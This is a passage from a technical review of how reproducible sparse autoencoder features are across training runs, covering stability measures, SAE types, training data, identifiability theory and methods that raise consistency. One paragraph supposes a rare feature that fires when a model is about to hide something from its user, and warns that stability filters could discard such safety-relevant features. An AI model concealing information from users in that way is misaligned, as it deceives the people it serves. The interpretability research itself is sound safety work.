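| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
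| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The first and last groups, which average 0.51 and 0.96, together contain only 1% of the features. For the other 99%, the averages rise from 0.74 to 0.89. Similarity also varies a great deal within each group. In the second group, the standard deviation is 0.30, so many of these fairly rare features match almost perfectly while others have no real counterpart.

Frequency is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular feature will reappear. Lim and colleagues tested it using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature fires more often than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.61 for Pythia-70m at $k = 64$ and 0.49 for GPT-2. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, and frequency seems to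 matter most for those features.

The other seed experiments also found that features that fire more often tended to be more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features appeared in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but many features that appeared in only one run fired more often than features that appeared in all nine.

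Even the rarest features deserve attention, because they can be important. Song and colleagues warn that people who select features for consistency may overlook rare behaviours and languages with little text. The same approach could also miss a feature for a kind of misbehaviour that hardly ever occurs in ordinary web text.

### Are TopK or ReLU SAEs more stable?

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE learns more reproducible features. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even when both used the same number of features per activation. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. Their comparison also includes JumpReLU, a variant that learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero.

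| SAE type | Features used per activation | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

When the ReLU and TopK SAEs used about the same number of features per activation, the ReLU SAE was far more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With 91 features per activation, the ReLU SAE reconstructed them about as well as the TopK SAE did with 32, and it was still more stable (76% compared with 62%). But a person trying to understand one activation then has to look at nearly three times as many features.

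Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 and their ReLU SAEs only 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.57. They chose the most consistent setting for each type, so that selection helped the ReLU SAEs as much as the others.

Dead features probably explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues report that many features in their ReLU SAEs fired very rarely or never. A feature that never fires learns nothing from the text, so there is no reason to expect it to resemble any feature in another run, but PW-MCC includes it in the average. For example, if 40% of a dictionary's features were dead with an average similarity of 0.10, and the live features averaged 0.72, the PW-MCC would be 0.47.

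By contrast, hardly any features in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs can have been dead. Dead features would normally count as unstable, and only 0.3% to 0.6% of features were unstable. Training included an extra loss term to revive features that had stopped firing.

Ghosh and colleagues provide some further support for ReLU. They matched SAEs trained on 50 million tokens to SAEs trained on 500 million, and found more strict matches for ReLU than for BatchTopK in all three models they tested. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because on Gemma 2 2B some of their ReLU SAEs used around 1,000 features per activation, while the BatchTopK SAEs used about 80 or 160. Their SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. If so, a dead feature could stay close to its starting point in both SAEs and count as a match.

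On balance, the features that fire seem to be more reproducible in ReLU SAEs, but the most careful comparisons all come from GPT-2. A test on Pythia or Gemma that counted only live features would help settle this. Dead features are a defect for anyone who has to use the whole dictionary, so a ReLU SAE with many of them is not a good choice, however stable its other features are.

### How much training data features need

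An SAE learns to rebuild activations long before its features settle. Ghosh and colleagues measured the gap in three models. For each number of training tokens, the table gives the share of features with a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE:

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
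| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |

Reconstruction barely changed over the same range. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of a model's ability to predict the next token remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. A score of 100% means no loss, and 0% means the model predicts no better than with the activations set to zero. One BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 98.4% after 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. Stopping training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore produce a dictionary that rebuilds activations well but shares very few features with one trained for longer.

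Features that fail the strict rule often still match partially. For the BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, 18% of features passed the threshold of 0.7, but 49% passed at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. Many features had apparently begun to turn towards the direction they would have after more training. The percentages in the table also could not reach 100%, because even two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would differ in some of their features.

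Seed experiments show the same improvement with longer training. Lim and colleagues saved their SAEs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. Excluding features that matched in only one of the two other runs, 15% were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion. At $k = 256$, however, the stable share stayed close to zero throughout, so more data did not make up for a poor choice of $k$. Song and colleagues found that PW-MCC rose during training for all seven types of SAE they tested, and it was still rising for BatchTopK SAEs when training ended.

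Gerasimov and colleagues varied training length the most, training SAEs for GPT-2 on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training therefore seems to stabilise mainly the features that reappear some of the time, and to leave a group that almost never reappears.

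### Does it matter where the text comes from?

The SAE's training text could also affect stability, because a model's activations on unfamiliar text may be harder to divide into features. *FaithfulSAE* tested whether the best training text is the model's own. The researchers prompted each model with only the marker that opens a text and collected about 100 million tokens of its output. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on this text and two on each alternative, then counted the features whose decoder directions matched one-to-one with a similarity of at least 0.7.

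The first alternatives were three collections of instructions and answers, which should be unfamiliar to the Pythia models because they had not been trained to follow instructions. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features were shared when the text was the model's own, and 22%, 22% and 13% when it came from the three instruction collections. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text and two of the collections all gave 71%, and the third gave 61%. For Pythia 2.8B, text from Pythia 1.4B also did slightly worse than the model's own text, at 23%, even though the two models had learned from the same data.

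Ordinary web text was a tougher competitor. The next comparison used the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages:

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 9% | 9% |

The model's own text never came first, and it came last for four of the five models. The researchers attribute this to web text being varied enough to cover most of what these models have learned. With only one pair of seeds for each entry, gaps of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that clearly unfamiliar text can make features less reproducible, but they are no reason to replace ordinary web text with model-generated text.

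Results differ much more between models than between texts. The 11% for Llama 3.1 8B is well below the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, even though they used a stricter rule. Short training may partly explain the gap. The SAEs in *FaithfulSAE* were trained on 100 million tokens, or 150 million for the largest model, and in other experiments features were still changing at that stage.

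SAEs trained on a model's own text did have one advantage over those trained on web text. In five of seven models, they had fewer features that fired on more than 10% of random token sequences. The researchers counted these features because a feature for a real concept should rarely fire on nonsense.

All the percentages in *FaithfulSAE* come from comparing two dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds. They don't measure how many features a dictionary trained on web pages would share with one trained on court opinions, which the researcher with the "legal citation" feature would want to know after switching collections.

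Ghosh and colleagues show that which activations are selected for training can affect an SAE, even when they all come from the same text. They compared a random sample with one chosen to be as spread out as possible. For Gemma 2 2B at 5 million tokens, the activation vectors in the spread-out sample were 29% longer on average. SAEs trained on spread-out samples reconstructed activations slightly less accurately, but in 79% of the comparisons, written descriptions of their features were better at predicting when those features would fire.

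## Why do some features fail to reappear, and does it matter?

A feature can fail to reappear because training did not find the best dictionary, or because several different dictionaries describe the activations about equally well. In GPT-2, the features that almost never reappear contribute little to the model's predictions on average, and many of them respond only to fragments of words. But averages over web text are a poor measure of how much features for rare concepts contribute, and those concepts may be the ones that matter for safety. A feature that reappears may also not correspond to anything the model uses.

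### When only one dictionary fits

Limiting how many features may fire at once can leave only one way to build an activation.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If an SAE can use two features at a time, it can build the activation (1, 1) from the first two features or from the third alone. If it can use only one, it has to use the third. In a language model, the same choice might arise between using two features, "American" and "legal citation", and using a single feature for "American legal citation".

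A dictionary meets the spark condition for a given $k$ if no activation can be built in two different ways from $k$ or fewer features. If one could, subtracting one way from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ features that adds up to zero. The condition therefore requires any $2k$ feature directions to be linearly independent, meaning none of them is a combination of the others. A space can't hold more independent directions than it has dimensions, so $2k$ can't exceed the number of dimensions in an activation. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so the largest $k$ for which the condition can hold is 256, the value at which Lim and colleagues found almost no stable features.

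Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that under this condition a large enough set of activations also determines the dictionary. Suppose each activation is an exact combination of at most $k$ features from some true dictionary, and every combination occurs often enough. Any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every activation exactly from at most $k$ features must then contain the same features, except for their order and scale.

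The case of $k = 2$ shows why. Activations that combine "Supreme Court" with "year" fill one plane, and those that combine "Supreme Court" with "abbreviation" fill another. A competing dictionary has to reconstruct each plane from a pair of its own features. The planes meet in a single line, the direction of "Supreme Court", so the dictionary needs a feature on that line. But if "Supreme Court" occurred only with "year", the data would determine only the plane the two features span, and many pairs of directions in that plane could reconstruct the activations equally well.

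### Assumptions that real SAEs break

The theorem assumes far more data than is practical. One version requires $k + 1$ activations for every possible set of $k$ features. For 16,384 features and $k = 64$, the main setting in the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, that comes to more than $10^{182}$ activations, while their longest training run used $10^{10}$ tokens. The theorem shows that this much data is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so the best dictionary may still be unique with less. But the theorem can't guarantee that for any real SAE.

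Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to TopK SAEs and listed the conditions for two SAEs to learn the same features. Each must use at most $k$ features per activation, which TopK ensures. Each must also reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, and its encoder must return the original feature values when given an activation built from them. Researchers can measure how closely an SAE meets those two requirements, and real SAEs fall short on reconstruction. The data must also contain the necessary combinations of concepts, which nobody can check because nobody knows the true concepts.

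*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes three more obstacles. Most SAEs allow only positive feature values, so their dictionaries often contain pairs of features with nearly opposite directions. Such a pair breaks the spark condition, because equal amounts of the two cancel out. Features that fire together may also have directions too similar to separate reliably. Finally, the encoder computes all its values in essentially one step and may miss the best combination even when the dictionary is correct.

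They also proved a less strict theorem. Two SAEs that reconstruct activations almost perfectly must learn almost the same features, as long as the features that fire together have sufficiently different directions and occur in varied enough combinations. The two sets of features must be more alike as reconstruction improves.

Nelson and colleagues proved that even two identical dictionaries can give different feature values for the same text, and their experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with $k = 40$ and matched features across runs. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But for a typical activation, the features active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in at least one, or about 23 of the 40 active in each run.

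Lim and colleagues found much closer agreement, probably because they tested only stable features, whereas Nelson and colleagues included all the poorly matched ones.

### Dictionaries that training can't improve

Ghosh and colleagues argue that two training runs must end with the same features if they have the same goal and enough data, training finds the best solution, and there is only one best solution. Seed experiments keep the goal and the data the same, so if the features differ, there must have been too little data, training must have missed the best solution, or there must be more than one.

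Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure of some features to reappear to how SAEs are trained. The SAE's loss is non-convex, so it has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve even though a very different dictionary might be better. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so the random starting point can determine which local optimum it reaches. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that such optima are common even in simple two-layer networks. Still, Paulo and Belrose note that one might have expected different local optima to share more features than they did.

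Experiments with artificial data show that ordinary SAEs can fail to recover a known dictionary. Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 known directions, with both positive and negative values. Pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.61. Allowing negative feature values raised this to 0.94, and an encoder that refined its answer over five steps, combined with a small change to the loss, raised it to 0.999. Much of the initial disagreement came from restricting feature values to be positive rather than from the random starting point.

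On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction of any SAE tested, but its dictionaries agreed slightly less than those of ordinary TopK SAEs (0.80 compared with 0.81). The paper concludes that the main remaining barrier is optimisation, the search for the best solution. That is plausible, but the artificial data was built with a true dictionary. Real activations may not have one, and then a better search would not make the runs agree.

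Some features fail to reappear partly because reconstruction depends surprisingly little on the exact feature directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder stayed fixed at random values. The fixed versions were only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions. When the decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points, the results closely matched those of fully trained ReLU SAEs. If so many dictionaries work almost equally well, the loss does little to steer training toward any particular one.

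### Too many or too few features for a concept

Song and colleagues used artificial data to test what happens when a dictionary is the wrong size. When they gave an SAE 160 features for 80 true concepts, it recovered the concepts with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The SAE used its spare features to represent the same concepts again in slightly different directions, and these near-duplicates varied between runs. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the first covers the 80 best matches and the second covers all 160 features.

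With 80 features for 800 concepts, the similarity to the true concepts was 0.74 and the similarity between runs was 0.62. Eighty features can't represent 800 concepts separately, so different runs can leave out or blend different concepts. Recovery was probably worse than it looks from these figures, because each activation contained only 20 numbers. In 20 dimensions, a feature's similarity to the closest of 800 random directions would typically be about 0.67, ignoring sign, and its similarity to the closest of 80 would be about 0.56.

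In real language, a few concepts are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 concepts into ten groups of 80 and made the $n$th group occur in proportion to $1/n$. The dictionary still had 80 features. The number of features $D_i$ that went to group $i$ grew faster than the group's probability $p_i$:

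$$D_i \propto p_i^{1.34}$$

By this formula, the most common group, which supplied 34% of the data, received about 36 features. A proportional division would have given it 27. The rarest group supplied 3.4% of the data and received fewer than two features to represent 80 concepts.

One dictionary can therefore be too large for some concepts and too small for others. An SAE trained on web text might have several near-duplicate features for commas and none for German legal citations. The comma features could vary between runs because commas can be divided in several equally good ways, while a feature for German legal citations might appear in only a few runs.

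A larger simulation with 400,000 concepts partly supports this account. With 80 or 160 features, how often a feature fired was only weakly related to how closely it matched across runs. The relationship was clearer with 1,000 features and strong with 10,000. But it almost disappeared in the ten-group experiment when the team made the frequencies much more unequal. Capacity and frequency are therefore only part of the explanation, which is consistent with how poorly frequency predicts reappearance in real models.

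### Different axes for the same subspace

Two runs can find the same region of activation space but describe it with different features. Suppose one run learns three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second run learns the rows of this matrix:

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the second set of features is a rotated copy of the first. Both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace and can rebuild any activation in it. For the activation (1, 2, 3), the first run's features have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the second run's have values of 2, 1 and 3. Multiplying each of the second run's directions by its value and adding the results gives (1, 2, 3) again.

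The entries of the matrix are also the cosine similarities between the two sets. Each feature in the first run has similarities of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 with the features in the second, so its best match is 0.67. At the usual threshold of 0.7, none of the features count as shared, even though the two sets span exactly the same subspace.

Sparsity limits this freedom. The first run represents the activation (3, 0, 0) with one feature, but the second needs all three, with values of 2, 2 and −1, and most SAEs don't allow negative values. If most activations lay close to the first run's axes, training would favour those axes. The choice of axes is free only if the activations spread through the subspace without clustering around particular axes, as they might for concepts that vary continuously or always occur together.

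Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 32 numbers each. Eighty of the true features had unrelated directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so those 20 break the spark condition. Across seeds, the 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The planes found in different runs still matched far better than chance. The researchers could also partly recover the 20 directions by subtracting the well-identified features from the activations and grouping what remained, but only because they knew there were 20 to find.

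Free choice of axes can't fully explain the low match rate, even in this experiment. If every run had filled the plane with 20 features, almost all of them should have had a match, because 20 directions in a plane leave few gaps wider than the 0.7 rule allows. The low rate suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane.

In GPT-2, the unstable features (those that reappeared in at most 5% of runs) spread over the equivalent of about 500 of the 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable features spread over about 620. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features in other runs about as well as those runs' own main directions did. This is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than it seems, because even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction.

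More convincingly, a simple classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run was about as accurate in another. Unstable features evidently come from a recurring region, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature results from a free choice of axes.

### What unstable features do

To test whether unstable features matter to the model, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then gave GPT-2 the altered reconstruction and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable features fire less often, the team removed four of them for every stable feature. Based on average firing rates, the removed unstable features fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable ones. Even so, removing them damaged both reconstruction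 and prediction much less than removing the stable ones.

Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. The team had a language model describe the features and kept the descriptions that predicted well enough where a feature fires. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

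The difference is sharpest at the lowest reappearance rates. Among features that reappeared in 5% to 10% of runs, only 20.9% of descriptions contained "substring" and 20.5% contained "phrase". The features that almost never reappear are therefore a fairly distinct group, and findings about them may not apply to the much larger group that sometimes reappears.

### Features in crowded regions

Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability that require only one training run. Their best single measure was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with more crowded neighbourhoods were more stable. They had expected isolated features to be more stable, because every run should have to find a direction that nothing else can replace, while a crowded region leaves many choices.

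For Pythia-70m at $k = 64$, crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.82. Combining it with five other measures, including how strongly a feature fires and how much reconstruction worsens without it, raised the AUC to 0.87. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-160m, so a team with one dictionary might be able to estimate which features would reappear without training another. In GPT-2, crowding was still the best single measure, but its AUC was only 0.70.

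Accidental matches don't seem to explain why crowding predicts stability. They could in principle, because both depend on cosine similarity and a feature in a dense region has more chances to match by accident. But when the team randomly rotated the second dictionary, crowding predicted which features matched best no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Matched features also fired on more similar text in crowded regions, whereas accidental matches would produce the opposite pattern. The median correlation between their values was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of stable features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. When the team counted a feature as stable only if its matches also fired on similar text, the AUC of the six measures hardly changed.

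They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts for which several features form in every run, while isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting point. Unstable features can be isolated even though they share a smaller subspace, because a subspace of 500 dimensions can hold thousands of features without any of them having close neighbours.

### Is instability harmless?

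One could conclude that most unstable features are unimportant, since they add little to reconstruction or prediction and many only detect pieces of words. In the abstract of their conference paper, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend using stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter", a way to screen out features that may not reflect the model.

But the experiment measured effects averaged over ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million, when a model is about to hide something from its user. Removing it could completely change the model's behaviour on that token but barely change the average loss. Rare features are also less likely to reappear, so a filter based on stability could discard the features a safety team is looking for.

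Some unstable features also help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that had reappeared in many runs and trained it a little further. During this training, some of the features moved towards directions that reappear less often. Since the training rewarded only reconstruction, the less stable directions must have had some value for reconstruction.

Other features that fail to reappear have clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found that features present in only one of nine runs had lower description scores on average, but a significant fraction still scored highly. The three examples they list all concern legal text. One is the Supreme Court citation feature. Another fires on "the" and other common words in formal legal language, with a score of 0.91, and the third fires on abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, with a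 score of 0.85. They chose these examples for their high scores, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

But a clear description is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge where the features fire. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially for the largest model.

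These scores don't mean that the trained models had learned nothing. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for "yellow" and a language model can easily describe it. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random input, and the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features in the random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every layer, while later layers of the trained models had features that fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

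A good description of an unstable feature is therefore not enough to show that the filter would discard something valuable, particularly if the description is about word fragments. Stability provides some of the missing evidence, since features from a random GPT-2 seldom reappear even when their descriptions score well. When nothing else is known about two features, it is reasonable to trust a stable one more than an unstable one, but the unstable one may still be useful.

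### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

A feature is faithful if it corresponds to something the model computes or uses. Song and colleagues warn that even highly consistent dictionaries can produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. In an extreme case, two SAEs could keep their feature directions fixed at the same random values throughout training. Their dictionaries would agree perfectly, but only because both runs started with those values.

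Less artificial runs also usually share the same training text, the same limit on active features and the same assumption that concepts are directions, and any of these can lead every run to the same mistake. If "Supreme Court" and "year" always occurred together in the training text, every dictionary might have a single feature for both, even if the model treats them separately. Something similar happened in radiomics, where a signature predicted survival in several groups of patients but was largely measuring tumour volume.

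Inconsistent features can also be faithful. In the artificial experiment with 160 features for 80 concepts, each run recovered the concepts well, although the runs agreed less with each other. Two rotated sets of axes can both describe a subspace correctly, though it would be a mistake to treat either set as the model's own units. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs give different mechanisms for the same model, they can't both be right. That holds if each SAE is taken to have found the only true set of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, leaves open whether "true" features exist.

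More direct evidence comes from changing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes as the feature's description predicts. For a rare feature, the test has to include text on which the feature fires, such as German court judgments for a feature that detects German legal citations.

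## Can dictionaries be trained so that more features reappear?

Several changes to training make a larger share of features reappear. The most promising are aligned training, which links an SAE's encoder and decoder, and pooling, which combines features from several runs. Some other gains are smaller than they look because the method removes most of the dictionary or gives every run the same starting point. A method can also raise agreement between runs without bringing features closer to what the model uses.

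These methods supplement choices that already help, such as longer training and a smaller $k$. Training on text the model generated worked no better than training on ordinary web text.

### Linking the encoder to the decoder

*Aligned Training* proposes constraining each feature's encoder weights $e$ and decoder direction $d$ so that $e \cdot d = 1$.

In an SAE with a single feature and no offsets, an activation of $3d$ gives the feature a value of $3(e \cdot d)$. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as $3(e \cdot d)\,d$, which is correct only if $e \cdot d = 1$, so 1 is the natural value for this product. In ordinary SAEs, many features have a product near 1, but another group has a product near 0. Features with a low product tend to lack a close counterpart in a second dictionary (the correlation was 0.65).

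To enforce the rule, the SAE learns an unrestricted vector $a$ for each feature and calculates the encoder weights from it:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

For $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (0.5, 0)$, the product $a \cdot d$ is 0.3. Adding $0.7d$ to $a$ gives $e = (0.92, 0.56)$, so $e \cdot d = 1$. Training adjusts $a$ and $d$ as usual, with no new setting to tune.

The main test of stability used TopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features and $k = 20$. Throughout training, dictionaries from two seeds were more similar with aligned training than without it, and the gap widened over time. The results are curves of average similarity, so they don't show what share of features reappeared. Aligned training also generally improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features, which made up about 20% of the 4,096 features in ordinary ReLU SAEs.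 A stricter rule that makes the encoder and decoder weights identical also reduced dead features, but made reconstruction worse.

Fewer dead features could explain part of the gain in similarity, because the average includes dead features. The rule removes little freedom, since it fixes one number per feature and each feature in the Gemma SAEs has 2,304 encoder weights. It probably helps mainly by preventing the group with products near 0 from forming. These SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, and features in other experiments were still changing at that point, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be after longer training.

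### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a common remedy for problems with many equally good solutions, which is to prefer the one with the smallest weights. The loss becomes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 \right)$$

where $\lambda_w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The decoder directions had a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder.

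On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$, the penalty cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of reproducible features therefore roughly doubled, from fewer than about 330 to about 600, while the number of other live features fell from about 16,000 to 1,100.

The authors suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they didn't test this. Small dictionaries can have high match rates. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 54% in one of 32,768, although the largest also used twice as many features per activation. But the largest dictionary had 17,856 matched features and the smallest had only 470, so choosing a dictionary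 by match rate alone would mean giving up most of those matched features.

The low agreement without the penalty is another reason for caution. Lim and colleagues found far more agreement on the same model and layer, also without a penalty, so the penalty may fix a problem that other training setups don't have.

The penalty also appeared to help with steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. The researchers sampled 300 features from each SAE and tried each on three prompts. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the concept in the feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0% (72 of 555).

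The second figure has a smaller denominator because 115 of the 300 features from the penalised SAE had no valid description. If those features count as failures, the success rate is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance. A user who considers only features with a description still gets a higher success rate.

### Pooling several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several SAEs without changing how each SAE was trained. They went through the features one at a time and added each to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7, which removed near-duplicates. They then estimated each pooled feature's probability of reappearing, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had the highest estimates, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

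For GPT-2, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the features with the lowest probabilities did worse than one that started from random weights and trained equally briefly. The team also ran four standard benchmarks, on which higher scores are better:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
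| Predicting from a description where a feature fires | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue by switching features off | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

In the third test, for example, a classifier that predicts people's professions has learned to rely on their gender. Researchers set the SAE features for gender to zero and check whether the classifier improves. The pooled SAE did slightly better on the two tests that only read features and slightly worse on the two that change them. The differences are small, so pooling probably did little harm.

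During the final training, some features' probability of reappearing fell from at least about 30% to nearly zero, which partly undid the selection. A team that wants a stable dictionary may therefore have to keep this stage short.

Pooling ten runs takes about ten times as much training as a single run, although stable features already dominated the new dictionary with a modest number of source SAEs. The reappearance probabilities describe agreement with ordinary runs, but a team that plans to replace its dictionary would also want to know how well two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs agree.

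Lim and colleagues could predict from one run which features were stable, which offers a possible shortcut. Their AUC for predicting stability from neighbour crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857 when they used more seeds to decide which features counted as stable. A filter based on such predictions could discard features that are unlikely to reappear, but it couldn't add features that the run had missed.

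*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a simpler way to combine SAEs trained with different seeds, which is to average their reconstructions. Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between runs. But the combined dictionary keeps every feature, including near-duplicates and features that never reappear, so eight dictionaries of 16,384 features become one of 131,072.

### Rewarding agreement and fixing an order

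Training can also directly reward agreement between dictionaries. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs together with a penalty that grew as their dictionaries became less alike. They also restarted any SAE with too many inactive features. On GPT-2, this mutual regularisation reduced the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at $k = 6$, but increased it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at $k = 30$. Each additional SAE requires more compute. A match between these SAEs is also no longer independent evidence that a feature is real, because they were trained to agree.

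A Matryoshka SAE puts its features in order. The first few hundred must rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first thousand, and so on. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gave every feature its own place in the order and found better consistency than with Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. A fixed order saves the work of matching features. But matching already ignores order, so a fixed order can raise the match rate only by changing which features the SAE learns, perhaps by making every run find the most useful ones first.

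Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, in which one dictionary has to work at several values of $k$. On GPT-2, 72% of its features were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. Explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. They also tried a loss that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced the share of unstable features but made reconstruction much worse.

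### Building features from data points

An ordinary SAE can place a feature direction anywhere, including far from any activation the model produces. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to prevent this in image models by building each direction from real activations. They first reduced the activations to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each feature direction is then a weighted average of the centres:

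$$D = WC$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, which stay fixed, and the rows of $D$ are the feature directions. Each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A feature with a weight of 0.75 on the centre (2, 0) and 0.25 on the centre (0, 4) has the direction (1.5, 1). In a relaxed version, each direction can move a short distance away from its weighted average of the centres.

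On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, matched features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93 with the relaxed version and 0.54 with TopK SAEs. Reconstruction was almost equally good.

### Runs that start from the same place

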